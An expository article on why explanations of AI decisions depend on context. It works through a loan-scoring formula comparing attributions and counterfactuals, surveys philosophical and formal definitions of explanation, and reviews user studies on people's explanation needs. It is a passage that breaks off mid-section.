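# Context in explainable AI: why explanations depend on the situation and why "context" is hard to define

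## What does it mean that an explanation of an AI system depends on context?

Explainable AI is the branch of AI research that develops ways for people to find out what an AI system did and why. It exists because many systems are opaque. Their developers can inspect every number inside them and still not be able to explain, in terms a person could follow, why a given input led to a given output. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, count random forests (which pool the predictions of many decision trees) and deep neural networks among these "black boxes". They also point out that the concern is old. MYCIN, a medical program from the 1970s, had a substantial component for explaining its advice.

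Researchers can either build an interpretable model, whose rule is simple enough for a person to read, or apply a separate procedure to an opaque model to produce an explanation after the fact. According to Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, nobody has a design for an interpretable large language model, so after-the-fact explanation is often the only option. Such an explanation may be global, covering how the model behaves in general, or local, covering a single decision.

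Martens and colleagues argue that no single account of a good explanation fits every case, because what makes an explanation good varies with the goals, the people and the circumstances. Claims like this are common in the field and easy to agree with, but a numerical example makes it clearer what depends on what.

### A refused loan

Suppose a bank scores loan applications with this formula:

score = 20 + 0.5 × income (in thousands) + 2 × years in current job − 0.4 × debt ratio (in per cent)

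The debt ratio is the share of income that goes on debts, and the bank approves any score of 45 or more. One applicant earns 50,000, has been in her job for 3 years and has a debt ratio of 40%. Her score is 20 + 25 + 6 − 16 = 35, and the bank turns her down. The average applicant, with an income of 60,000, 5 years in the job and a debt ratio of 30%, scores 48. (A real scoring model would usually be much harder to read. This one is simple so that anyone can check the arithmetic.)

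The refusal is the thing to be explained, which philosophers call the explanandum. One common explanation is a feature attribution, which gives each input a number for its contribution to the output. About seven in ten of the 34 researchers and practitioners whom Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed had used attributions. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, a widely used attribution method. It shows that for a linear formula like the bank's, if the inputs vary independently, each contribution is the weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average value. Income contributes 0.5 × (50 − 60) = −5, years in the job 2 × (3 − 5) = −4, and the debt ratio −0.4 × (40 − 30) = −4. These add up to −13, the difference between the applicant's score of 35 and the average score of 48.

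These numbers make sense only as a comparison with the average applicant. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of such methods, argue that every attribution rests on assumptions like this one, including an answer to "Compared to what?" If the bank instead compared her with a typical applicant her own age, who earns, say, 50,000, has 2 years in the job and has a debt ratio of 20%, the contributions would be 0 for income, +2 for time in the job and −8 for debt. Income would no longer be part of the explanation, and debt would be the only factor counting against her, although neither the model nor the decision has changed. The right comparison depends on the question someone is asking.

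The other common form is a counterfactual explanation, which states a change to the input that would have changed the output. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed that companies could give people these explanations without disclosing the internal workings of their algorithms. For this applicant, a debt ratio of 15% rather than 40% would have been enough to get the loan. So would an income of 70,000, or 8 years in the job. Wachter and colleagues start from the smallest change that would be enough, but 25 percentage points of debt ratio, 20,000 in income and five years in the job have no common unit. They also concede that the smallest change is not always the most helpful, because the person may not be able to make it.

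| Input | Applicant | Average applicant | Weight | Attribution | Value that would bring approval on its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (thousands) | 50 | 60 | 0.5 | −5 | 70 |
| Years in job | 3 | 5 | 2 | −4 | 8 |
| Debt ratio (%) | 40 | 30 | −0.4 | −4 | 15 |

The attributions and the counterfactual are both faithful. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the system computed, and both of these follow from the formula by arithmetic. Faithfulness differs from plausibility. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that an explanation can be fluent and persuasive and still miss the computation behind the output. For example, a letter that blamed the refusal on missed payments would sound reasonable, but the formula has no input for missed payments. Since the attributions and the counterfactual are both faithful, accuracy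 can't be the reason if one serves somebody better than the other.

Even whether an explanation counts as faithful to the model depends on the test. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, compare three existing tests and prove that any two of them can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. One test checks whether the attributions predict how the score moves when the inputs change. The −5 for income fails this test because it predicts that cutting income by one thousand would raise the score by 5 points, when the score in fact falls by 0.5. The bare weights (0.5, 2 and −0.4) would pass perfectly. Yet −5 is exactly right as a statement of how far income put this applicant below the average one. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that anyone choosing a test has to justify the choice by what the explanation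 claims about the model and by the setting in which people will use the explanation.

### What four people can do with the same two explanations

The applicant wants the loan. The counterfactual gives her a target debt ratio of 15%, and she can work out whether she could reach it. The attributions give her no target and may mislead her. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, interviewed nine people without machine-learning training about an imaginary request for a higher credit-card limit. They asked which inputs mattered most, whether a given input had helped or hurt, what would happen if that input rose, and what the customer could change to reach a certain score. Attributions can answer the first two questions, while counterfactuals can answer only the last.

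The participants mostly read the information correctly, but they also used it to answer the other questions, which it did not address. Seven of the nine assumed that the inputs in a counterfactual were the most important ones for the original decision. In the loan case, they would have chosen the debt ratio, even though income has the largest attribution. Four used the size and sign of an attribution to predict what would happen if the input changed, and one of them reasoned that inputs with negative contributions were too low and had to be raised. A loan applicant who followed that rule here would increase her debts. Nine interviews are too few to estimate how common such mistakes are.

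The attributions are more useful to a loan officer deciding whether to accept the score. They show three moderate shortfalls and no severe one, and the officer can check whether each figure misrepresents the applicant. For example, "3 years" understates her experience if she also spent ten years with another employer in the same trade. The counterfactual about debt would not prompt the officer to check this, but it is more useful when the officer calls to tell her she was rejected.

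The developer who maintains the model wants to know whether it works properly, but a single refusal is a very small sample of its behaviour. The developer can use the attributions to check quickly that each input moves the score in a sensible direction. The counterfactual marks a point on the boundary between refusal and approval, so the developer can run the model at 16% and at 14% to confirm that the decision changes. The developer needs many other cases to judge whether 2 points per year in the job is a sensible weight.

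An auditor who suspects discrimination learns the least from these explanations. The formula doesn't use sex as an input, but years in the current job may well be lower for women who took time out to raise children, and a −4 on one file can't reveal a pattern across thousands. Counterfactuals are a further worry because the bank chooses which ones to disclose. Martens and colleagues imagine a bank that gives a rejected applicant a counterfactual about income, job tenure and loan size, but doesn't disclose that a man with the same details would have got the loan.

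### Changing the situation one element at a time

The comparison of these four people changes two things at once, because they differ in what they are trying to do as well as in who they are. Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021), in *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, provide a way to pull the pieces apart. They describe context as something that a given situation sets, in the interaction between a stakeholder, a system, a task and an environment. A stakeholder is anyone with an interest in the system's behaviour, and the stakeholder who receives a particular explanation is the explainee. Context, in a working sense broad enough to cover most of this research, is then whatever about those four elements changes how good an explanation is. (It has nothing to do with a language model's context window, the text that such a model can take in at once.)

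Two applicants with the same task, getting approved next time, can need different explanations. An applicant who has some statistical training and knows that the formula is linear can work out her target from the attributions. Her debt ratio is 10 percentage points above the average, which lowers her score by 4 points, or 0.4 for each percentage point. She is 10 points short of the threshold, so the ratio has to fall by 25 percentage points, to 15%. The counterfactual adds nothing for her, but an applicant without that training needs it. Both belong to the same stakeholder group, which is a problem for any scheme that assigns one explanation to each group. Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable AI*, describe a loan demonstration by IBM that has separate displays for the bank customer, the loan officer and the data scientist. Their interviews with 18 professionals suggest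 that this is too coarse, since people in one group can hold different responsibilities, and all but two of those interviewed had worked in more than one role.

The same person can need an explanation for different tasks. Wachter and colleagues distinguish three things that someone affected by a decision may want to do: understand it, contest it, or get a different result in future. Suppose the applicant finds that the bank recorded her debt ratio wrongly and the true figure is 30%. If she wants to contest the decision, the attribution of −4 is valuable because the error lowered her score by exactly that much. However, her corrected score of 39 still means a refusal, and 30% is still well above the 15% in the counterfactual. If she only wanted to plan next year's budget, she could ignore the attributions.

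How useful the explanation is also depends on the system. With the bank's formula, an applicant who overshoots the target for her debt ratio is safe, since a ratio of 10% gives 47. Each further year in her job also adds 2 points. She has no margin on income, though. With a debt ratio of 15% and an income of 49,000, she would score 44.5. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar applicant whom a bank advises to raise her account balance from $4,000 to $14,000. She plans to save for two years, assuming that a higher balance can only help and that being two years older will not matter. The paper shows that both assumptions can fail with a random forest, because its boundary between approval and refusal may be jagged. A counterfactual from such a model can be correct about the one point it names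 and still be poor advice, and the applicant cannot tell from the explanation which sort of model the bank uses.

The environment covers surrounding conditions such as law, time pressure and what is at stake. Shanklin and colleagues explain that a lender in the United States that refuses credit must send the applicant a notice with the "principal reasons". In the attributions, income ranks first and the debt ratio and years in the job tie for second, so a bank that wanted to list two reasons would need a rule for choosing between the tied inputs. If the bank copied the counterfactual into the notice, it would leave out income, the input with the largest contribution. Langer and colleagues cite evidence that people under time pressure understand less from the same information, so a table of attributions that helps an officer with plenty of time may be no use to one who is rushed.

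The effect of one element of context can depend on another, which is called an interaction effect. The applicant with statistical training did well with the attributions because the formula is a straight line in each input. If the model's inputs acted jointly, the same division would give her a wrong target. Günther and colleagues show how far off such reasoning can be with a model that predicts heart disease. Among similar patients, the attribution for age rises with age, yet for one of those patients, raising the age and holding everything else fixed lowers the predicted risk. Her training is therefore a clear advantage with one system and perhaps a liability with the other, if it makes her trust her arithmetic. A study that varied only the readers' expertise or only the model could not detect this interaction. Langer and colleagues expect a similar interaction for detail, which tends to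 help expert developers and hinder novices, and probably helps neither when they are in a hurry.

### Three problems in one phrase

"Explanations depend on context" combines three separate problems, and solving one doesn't solve the others. The easiest is to show that the dependence exists, and the loan case is enough to do this in principle. Finding out how much it matters to real people takes experiments, which are scarcer than the number of explanation methods would suggest. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to classify 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. The model classified 77% as proposing a new method and 11% as including a study with users.

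Langer and colleagues say that "context" has no agreed definition. Researchers disagree about whether designers can list in advance what a context includes or whether people produce it as they act.

A bank could record all four elements for every applicant and still not know whether a given explanation will help the next applicant. Langer and colleagues hold that nobody can anticipate every contextual influence without knowing the concrete situation, but that people who develop explanations still have to try.

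## Why does the right explanation depend on the question being asked?

A loan applicant who asks "Why was I turned down?" could be asking any of several questions. She may want to know why the bank refused her but approved her neighbour, why it refused her this year after lending to her before, or what it hopes to achieve by considering how long applicants have held their jobs. A good answer to one of these questions may not answer another. Philosophers of science had a theory of this by 1980, and several later definitions of explainable AI use a similar idea.

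### What a why-question leaves unsaid

In *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation* (1980), the philosopher Bas van Fraassen treats every explanation as an answer to a why-question. Three things determine which question someone has asked. The topic is the fact to be explained, the contrast class is the set of alternatives the questioner has in mind, and the relevance relation is the kind of reason that would count as an answer.

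His example is a warped conductor in a power station. An engineer who asks why it warped may be comparing it with another conductor that didn't, or with its own earlier shape. She may want the events that led to the warping, the standing conditions that allowed it (such as a magnetic field of a certain strength), or the function the warped shape serves. The sentence "Why is this conductor warped?" is the same in every case, so the listener has to infer from the situation which comparison she is making and what kind of answer she wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* quotes his conclusion that explanation is "a three-term relation between theory, fact, and context".

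The contrast matters in the same way for the loan. Suppose the applicant, who scored 35, asks about a neighbour who earns the same as she does but has 8 years in his job and a debt ratio of 35%. His score is 20 + 25 + 16 − 14 = 47, so the bank approved him.

| | Applicant | Average applicant | Contribution against the average | Neighbour | Contribution against the neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
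| Income (thousands) | 50 | 60 | −5 | 50 | 0 |
| Years in job | 3 | 5 | −4 | 8 | −10 |
| Debt ratio (%) | 40 | 30 | −4 | 35 | −2 |
| Score | 35 | 48 | −13 | 47 | −12 |

When the applicant is compared with the neighbour, income is not a reason, as in the comparison with a typical applicant her own age, but years in the job is now the main reason. This answer is also simpler, because one difference is enough to account for the two decisions. If she had his 8 years in the job and kept her own income and debt ratio, she would score 45 and get the loan. In the comparison with the average applicant, no one or two differences are enough. With average income and average time in the job, she would still score only 44.

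A why-question can also rest on a false assumption. According to van Fraassen, it presupposes that the topic is true and the alternatives are false, and it doesn't arise among people who don't accept this. If the neighbour earned 40,000, he would score 42 and the bank would have refused him too. The right response to "Why me and not him?" would then be to point out that the bank would have refused both. An attribution tool would still return +5, −10 and −2, because it explains a difference in scores, and a reader could easily mistake those numbers for reasons the bank treated them differently.

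People who agree on the contrast may still want different kinds of reason. The applicant may want a fact from her own history, such as a job change three years ago. The developer wants the weight of 2 points per year that turned this history into a low score. A regulator may ask what the bank gains by counting years in the job at all, and no attribution can answer that because the bank's purpose is not one of the inputs.

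Van Fraassen judges an answer by how likely it is to be true, how strongly it favours what happened over the alternatives, and whether another answer makes it irrelevant. He illustrates irrelevance with a university that admitted a smaller share of women than of men. Each department admitted both at about the same rate, but women tended to apply to departments with lower admission rates. If Janet was rejected and we already know she applied to study history, the fact that she is a woman does not explain her rejection any further.

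The same reasoning applies to the bank's formula, where an applicant's sex adds nothing for someone who already knows her income, debt ratio and years in the job. An auditor who suspects discrimination need not be satisfied with an explanation based on those inputs alone. On van Fraassen's account, one answer can displace another only if it answers the question being asked, and the auditor is asking about the social pattern behind the inputs.

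He admitted that this part of the theory was incomplete. To judge whether a reason favours the refusal, people have to set aside some of what they know, including the fact that the bank refused her. He had no rule for what to set aside, and he thought that choice also depended on context.

### Does the dependence go any deeper?

Critics can accept all of this about contrasts and still deny that explanation depends on context in an important way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people's interests obviously affect what they want explained, and that traditional theories of explanation can accommodate this. The encyclopedia's *Notes to 20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* add that the dependence can disappear when someone states the contrast explicitly. For example, the answer to "Why did she score 12 points less than this neighbour?" is 0, −10 and −2, whoever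 asks. Context would be a problem for the traditional theories only if interests still determined what explains what once the question was fully stated.

Van Fraassen seems to think that causes and effects can trade places in an explanation when interests change. In his story, the height of a tower explains the length of its shadow, until a maid reveals that the owner chose the height so that the shadow would cover a certain terrace. Now the shadow seems to explain the tower's height. Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon replied, in *Van Fraassen on Explanation* (1987), that the owner's desire for a shadow explains the height and the shadow itself does not. This seems right, and it means that the story doesn't show such a reversal.

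Kitcher and Salmon also objected that the theory puts no limit on what can count as a relevance relation. Someone could define a relation of "astral influence" and use the positions of the planets to explain when a person died. A defender can answer that current science rules this relation out. But then, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, a scientific explanation is little more than whatever current science accepts as one, which doesn't help when scientists disagree about whether a theory explains something. Without some limit, a bank could also tell a trusting applicant any story that satisfied her and call it an explanation.

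### Choosing among true causes

In *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025) hold that a "because" statement is true only if it cites an actual cause. For example, "the bank refused her because of her time in the job" is true only if her time in the job was an actual cause of the refusal. This rules out explanations that cite astral influence. Most events have many actual causes, and a cooperative speaker chooses among them by how much each would help the listener.

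In one example, a thatched house catches fire during a drought, and Bob, whose own roof is thatched, asks why. He knows about the thatch and the drought but not how fires start. He considers four possibilities equally likely: only the thatch matters, only the drought matters, both are needed, or either is enough.

Suppose the fire required both thatch and drought. "Because the roof was thatched" and "because of the drought" are then equally true. The first answer rules out the possibility that only drought matters, so Bob becomes certain that thatch causes fires and can decide about his own roof. The second rules out only the possibility that thatch alone matters. If Bob takes it literally, his confidence that thatch is a cause falls from three in four to two in three, so a true explanation has made his belief less accurate.

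Harding and colleagues measure how good an explanation is by what it does for the listener:

goodness = expected reward after hearing the explanation − expected reward without it

If the result is negative, the speaker would have done better to say nothing. In the full model, the listener also reasons about why the speaker chose those words. A faithful explanation of the loan refusal can easily have a negative result. Suppose the applicant has been offered a new job at 55,000 and plans to reapply in a year. She will score 37 if she stays where she is, with 4 years in her job, and 33.5 if she moves, with 1 year.

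If she is equally likely to do either without an explanation, her expected score is 35.25. A loan officer who tells her that income was the largest factor, which is true compared with the average applicant, may persuade her to move, which would lower her expected score by 1.75 points. An officer who persuades her to stay by mentioning her short time in the job would raise it by 1.75 points.

The calculation only works because the officer knows which decision she faces. For cases where the speaker doesn't know, Harding and colleagues propose scoring an explanation instead by how well it would help the listener choose a change that would reverse the outcome. This suits an applicant who wants the loan, but an auditor may need something else. The examples also assume that the speaker knows all the causes and wants only to help. A bank may not know all the causes, and it may not want only to help,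 particularly if the most useful explanation would also help the applicant challenge the decision.

### One model, three purposes

Nyrup and Robinson (2022) apply similar ideas to medical AI in *Explanatory pragmatism*. They call a system explainable to an audience to the extent that an explainer can give that audience the information it needs to draw the inferences required for the purposes that matter in the conversation.

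They try this out on a model that predicts whether patients with disorders of consciousness after a brain injury will recover within 12 months. Its developers said, with some justification, that it had "good interpretability". The model is linear, like the bank's formula, and its nine inputs are all clinical facts or brain-scan measurements that a neuroscientist would recognise. It was 88% accurate on external validation data.

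Nyrup and Robinson consider the model highly explainable for researchers who want to compare its findings with earlier studies. It is less explainable for a physician deciding whether to adopt it at a hospital with a different population. Childhood poverty, depression and antidepressants can all affect activity in one of the brain networks the model relies on, and neuroscientists don't know enough about this network to say whether the predictions would remain accurate there.

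A doctor treating a patient has another problem if a blood test suggests recovery and the model predicts the opposite. How much weight the test deserves depends on whether it measures a by-product of the same brain activity or something independent, and the model doesn't show which. More detail about the formula would not help with either decision, because most of the missing knowledge is about the brain. So simplicity, which people often treat as what makes a model explainable, was enough for only one of the three purposes.

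The purposes in this definition are those of whoever is discussing whether the system is explainable, and they may differ from the audience's own. The loan applicant may care only about getting approved next time, but a regulator can still hold that an adequate explanation has to enable the applicant to contest the decision. Nyrup and Robinson see this as an advantage because it exposes disagreements about what people ought to be able to do, which no measurement of the system could settle.

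They also partly accept the astrology objection. They agree that the positions of the stars would be a good explanation if a coma patient's relatives believed in astrology and the explanation's only purpose were to help the relatives tell a coherent story about the illness. But they reply that this is rarely the only purpose, since people usually also want the story to be true, and that offering relatives only a coherent story could be paternalistic and manipulative. They therefore treat truth as a purpose that nearly always applies, whereas Harding and colleagues make it part of the meaning of "because".

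### Definitions with a letter for context

Software engineers want definitions that they can turn into requirements, so theirs are more compact. *Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems* (Bohlender and Köhl, 2019) defines an explanation relative to an explanandum (the thing to be explained) and a target group. A representation of some information is an explanation if processing it makes any representative member of the group understand the explanandum. A system is explainable, with respect to that explanandum and that group, if the system itself, another program, a human expert or something else can produce such an explanation.

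Their example is a car navigation system that directs the driver off the motorway and back onto it at the next opportunity. An engineer could find the reason, an accident on the motorway, in the log of incoming traffic messages. The average driver could not, but would understand a symbol on the map marking the accident. Calling the system explainable therefore makes sense only if one also says what it can explain and to whom.

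Bohlender and Köhl mention context only as a possible extension, for instance to allow for limits on time. They added it with other colleagues in the same year, in a definition that requires the group to understand the explanandum "in context C". Chazette and colleagues (2021) kept context in their definition, which calls a system S explainable if some entity, by giving information, enables an addressee A to understand an aspect X of S in context C. Droste, Deters and colleagues (2024) observe in *Explanations in Everyday Software Systems* that this definition gives examples of aspects but doesn't define which ones a system should explain.

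The contents of C are even less clear. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) compares these definitions and discusses what C would contain for a smart coffee machine. It lists people, environmental conditions and time, but also the explainee and the explanandum, which already have their own letters. If so, changing the explainee changes both A and C, and nobody could tell from the definition whether the person or the setting made the difference.

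They do make one useful distinction, between the situation to be explained and the situation in which the user reads the explanation. A single C combines the two. For example, a user whose coffee order fails may learn only later, from his phone, that the machine was cleaning itself. Similarly, a loan applicant refused in March may have paid off some of her debts by the time she reads the bank's reason in June.

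Dominik and Drechsler (2026), in *Behavior-Driven Explainability*, use a formula that is much more precise about one part of context, what the addressee already believes. It comes from a 2022 framework by Fey, Fränzle and Drechsler. The addressee has a model of how the system works (M_A) and beliefs about the situation (B_A), but can't derive the phenomenon T from them. The letter X now stands for the explanation, and X succeeds if T follows once the addressee adds it to her beliefs:

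M_A, B_A + X ⊨ T

The symbol ⊨ means that the left side is enough to establish the right side. X can overwrite the addressee's false beliefs.

The same refusal can call for different explanations, depending on what the applicant already knows. An applicant who knows the bank's formula, its threshold and her own recorded figures needs no explanation, because she can work out that she scores 35 and is refused. Another applicant with the same figures may know the formula but count five years with a previous employer, so she expects to be credited with 8 years, score 45 points and get the loan. She only needs to be told that the bank counts just her current job. A third may know her figures but not how the bank uses them, so she needs to learn something about the formula itself.

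However, the logical condition alone is too easy to meet. "The bank refused you" would meet it, because anyone who adds T to her beliefs can derive T. A lie about missed payments would also meet it if the applicant believed that missed payments lead to refusal. Dominik and Drechsler avoid the circular answer by building X only from the conditions and actions that lead to an outcome, and they guard against made-up ones by taking them from a written specification of the system.

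They demonstrate the method on a processor design. A program runs without errors when it stores a four-byte number at address 0, 12 or 24, but fails at address 34. The explanation combines the specification's rule that the address must be divisible by 4 with the fact that 34 isn't. A programmer who already knew the rule would only need to be told that the address was 34. The method requires a specification, which a model that has learned its behaviour from data usually doesn't have.

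| Account | Parts of context it names | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Van Fraassen | Contrast, kind of reason, accepted background knowledge | How a situation selects them |
| Harding and colleagues | Listener's beliefs and decision, cost of the message | Which decision, if the speaker doesn't know |
| Nyrup and Robinson | Explainer, audience, purposes | Which purposes ought to count |
| Bohlender and Köhl | Target group, explanandum | Purpose, setting, what understanding is |
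| Chazette and colleagues | Addressee, aspect, "context C" | What C contains |
| Dominik and Drechsler | Addressee's model and beliefs | Purpose, setting, choice among sufficient explanations |

The accounts are most precise about what the explainee knows and least precise about the environment. The model of Harding and colleagues could include time pressure as a larger penalty for long messages. The definition with C can include time pressure, law and anything else, but it doesn't specify what difference any of them would make.

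### What faithfulness can't decide

A developer of explanation methods might object that this makes explanation sound more subjective than it is. Whether an attribution matches the model's computation doesn't depend on who is reading it. Bohlender and Köhl themselves treat information as independent of the reader, and use this to distinguish faithful explanations from made-up stories. The philosopher Michael Strevens, whose view Harding and colleagues oppose, compares philosophers who study how scientists communicate to astronomers who study atmospheric distortion in order to see the stars more clearly. On this view, researchers should find the faithful explanation first and leave context to whoever designs the display.

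The objection holds once somebody has fixed the question. If the bank compares her with this neighbour, −10 for years in the job is correct for every reader. But the comparison with the average applicant is just as faithful, and so is the counterfactual about her debt ratio. A bank with 10,000 approved customers could compare her with each of them, and every comparison would be faithful to the formula. Requiring faithfulness rules out the letter about missed payments, but it doesn't settle which of the other explanations to give. The bank can't leave that choice to the display designer either, because that choice determines which input comes first.

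The bank could publish the whole formula instead of choosing a comparison, since every comparison follows from it. But the applicant would then have to choose one and do the arithmetic herself, which is feasible with three inputs but not with a large random forest.

Researchers who study the users of explanations have reached a similar view. *Explanations as Dialogues* (2026) credits human-centred work on explainable AI with challenging the assumption that technical fidelity is enough. In *Explanatory Pragmatism 2.0*, Nyrup, Connelly and colleagues (2026) hold that an explanation's quality depends on both its faithfulness and how well it fits the participants' goals, tools and contexts.

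Whether explanations must always be faithful is more controversial. Leue and colleagues include faithfulness in their definition by requiring "provably correct" information. They want explanations to follow from provably correct models of both the system and its context, but they concede that a model of the context involves idealisation and is hard to make completely correct. A strict reading of their definition would therefore rule out most explanations in real settings.

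Nyrup and Robinson leave room for the view that, for a terminally ill patient, a meaningful story might sometimes matter more than an accurate one. Whatever its merits in medicine, this argument is weak for loan decisions, because an applicant who acts on a false explanation may spend years improving the wrong thing.

Morreale, Serrà and Mitsufuji (2026) suggest that explanations may emerge from the interaction of the model, its interpreters, the data, the tools and the social setting, rather than already existing inside the model, as the objection assumes. The neighbour calculation supports a weaker version of this view. The −10 is not in the bank's formula and appears only when someone picks a neighbour to compare her with, but everyone who then does the arithmetic gets the same number.

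## How do people's needs for explanation change between settings?

Faithfulness doesn't settle which question an explanation should answer. One way to find out is to ask the people who will receive it, as researchers have done with members of the public, older people, doctors and AI developers. Their answers vary between settings, sometimes widely. It is often hard to say why, because a new setting tends to change several things at once. Few studies have varied one element of context (stakeholder, task, system or environment) while holding the other three fixed.

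### Giving up explanations for accuracy

In February 2019, two citizens' juries in Manchester and Coventry considered whether AI systems should explain their decisions even if that made the decisions less accurate. A citizens' jury is a group of ordinary people who hear expert witnesses and deliberate before they vote. Each jury had 18 members and lasted five days. The organisers picked the jurors from 451 applicants to roughly match the population of England (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021, *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*).

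The jurors chose between three systems. System A was less accurate than a human expert, but people could trace its reasoning from start to end. System B, a random forest, was as accurate as an expert. People could find out which inputs mattered but not how. System C used deep learning. It was more accurate than an expert and gave no explanation. The jurors faced this choice in four scenarios: diagnosing a stroke, matching a donated kidney to a patient, shortlisting job applicants, and a criminal justice case that depended on whether someone would reoffend.

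The jurors also answered two questions about explanations. The last two columns of the table show how many considered an explanation very or fairly important, and how many thought it would matter very much or quite a lot if system C gave almost no explanation.

| Scenario (36 jurors) | A: full explanation | B: partial explanation | C: no explanation | Explanation important | Lack of one under C matters |
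|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 | 10 | 9 |
| Kidney transplant | 1 | 2 | 33 | 13 | 4 |
| Recruitment | 7 | 20 | 9 | 24 | 22 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 | 26 | 26 |

The votes alone don't show whether jurors cared less about explanations in healthcare or only cared more about accuracy there. Their other answers suggest that they did care less about explanations, since 26 jurors considered one important in the criminal justice case and only 10 did in the stroke case. In the kidney case, 13 jurors considered an explanation important, but only four thought it would matter much if the most accurate system didn't provide one. At least nine jurors therefore seem to have wanted an explanation, but not if it meant using a less accurate system.

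One group of jurors compared getting a kidney to winning a lottery: "When you win the lottery you just need to know that you won". But a rejected job applicant could use an explanation to do better next time, as the loan applicant could use a counterfactual. Jurors also thought that data about job applicants and offenders were more likely to be subjective or biased, and that explanations would make this easier to spot. They worried less about accuracy in recruitment because a job may not have one best candidate.

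Patients may still need explanations. Some jurors who chose system B in the healthcare scenarios thought an explanation might help a patient avoid another stroke. The need for an explanation seems to depend on whether the person can act on it, which can differ between two patients in the same hospital.

The same jurors compared the same three levels of accuracy and explanation in each scenario, so the stakeholders and the systems stayed fixed while the task and the environment changed together. However, the witnesses also differed, which Van der Veer and colleagues acknowledge may have affected the votes. The healthcare witnesses included a patient waiting for a kidney and a support worker from a stroke charity. The witnesses in the other two scenarios were recruitment staff and criminal justice experts, who would use such systems but not be subject to their decisions. The result for recruitment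 also depends heavily on Coventry, where 14 of the 18 jurors chose system B, while the Manchester jurors split evenly between the three systems.

A survey of dermatology patients seems to contradict the juries. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* reports that explainability accounted for 26.6% of patients' preferences and diagnostic accuracy for 20.6%. About 42% of the patients said they would not rely on an AI system if neither they nor their clinician could trace how it reached a decision.

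Much of the difference may come from how the studies asked the question. The dermatology study was a conjoint survey, in which people compare hypothetical products and researchers work out how much each feature influenced their choices. A feature's weight depends partly on how much it varies between the products. If the products differ only slightly in accuracy, accuracy will look unimportant. The jurors had to choose between a system that was worse than a human expert and one that was better. They had also spent days discussing the matter, and a stroke is more urgent than most skin complaints, so the two results may not conflict.

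The contrast is sharper when no trade-off with accuracy is mentioned. Van der Veer and colleagues cite a survey in which 88% of 170 physicians preferred explainable AI, but the physicians weren't asked to give up any accuracy for it. Sometimes a simple model is as accurate as a complex one, so there is no trade-off and the jury votes don't apply.

### Six decisions and six kinds of explanation

Ahn and Alikhani (2025), in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, studied which kinds of explanation people prefer. They randomly assigned each of 698 adults in the United States to one of six written scenarios: a refused loan, a navigation app predicting a late arrival, a good or a bad medical diagnosis, and a good or a bad film recommendation. Participants rated their scenario from 1 to 5 for its stakes, its urgency and the professional knowledge it required. They then ranked six explanations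 of the decision by level of detail, understandability, usefulness, trustworthiness and overall preference.

The "complete" explanation listed every factor, and another was a counterfactual. A third contrasted the participant with someone who had the opposite outcome, and a fourth contrasted the participant's current situation with their earlier one. The other two compared the participant with people who had the same outcome, one briefly and one in detail.

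Across all the scenarios, the complete explanation came first on every measure. This is awkward for the common view that people prefer short explanations built around a contrast. But in the loan scenario the counterfactual and the contrast with a successful applicant were the most popular. For the late arrival, a contrast with the driver's usual journey did about as well as the complete explanation, and for the bad diagnosis so did a contrast with a healthier patient. (In their discussion, Ahn and Alikhani describe contrasts as less effective in urgent and win-or-lose situations, which is the opposite of what these results suggest.)

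Participants rated the refused loan, the bad diagnosis and the late arrival as more urgent and higher in stakes than the film recommendations, so it is hard to tell whether urgency or stakes affected the rankings. Random assignment made the groups of participants comparable, but the system, the task and the environment all changed with the scenario. The medical and film scenarios had good and bad versions, so outcomes can be compared within each of those domains. No scenario had an approved loan, so the popularity of the counterfactual could be due to the loan setting or to the refusal.

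The ratings give some idea of how a setting might influence what people want. Participants felt more motivated to look into the loan refusal and the bad diagnosis than into the film recommendations. They felt less able to make sense of the medical information on their own, and those with the navigation app felt they had less opportunity to weigh their options. However, many of the effects in the statistical model were small. For example, a good diagnosis lowered the detail rating for the contrast with one's own past by 0.11 on a standardised scale.

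People in the same scenario also disagreed about comparisons. Of the 77 who commented on them, 13 wanted no comparisons at all, 14 objected to comparisons with other people, and 17 liked comparisons with people similar to themselves. Some loan applicants would presumably find it useful to hear that a neighbour got the loan because he had been in his job five years longer, and others would resent it.

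Rankings are also only relative, so the explanation in first place may still be a bad one. A ranking cannot show whether people need an explanation more when a bank refuses them a loan than when a website recommends the wrong film, because every participant had to rank all six explanations in either case. The jury questions about importance are better evidence on this point.

### Reminders and emergencies

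Mathur, Rahman and Desai (2026), in *Tell Me Why, When, and How*, came closer to changing only the situation. They showed 140 older adults, aged 66 on average, illustrated stories with recorded speech. In each story, a voice assistant called Robin gave a man living alone either a routine reminder or an emergency alert, and then explained why.

Half of the explanations cited something the man had told Robin before, and half cited current sensor data from his home. For example, Robin could explain a reminder to take out the rubbish by saying that he prefers to do it on Thursdays after breakfast, or that a sensor shows the bin is full. Every participant saw eight situations with both sources, and rated Robin and its explanations on seven measures: empathy, likeability, trust, intelligence, willingness to adopt the assistant, reliance on it, and satisfaction with the explanations.

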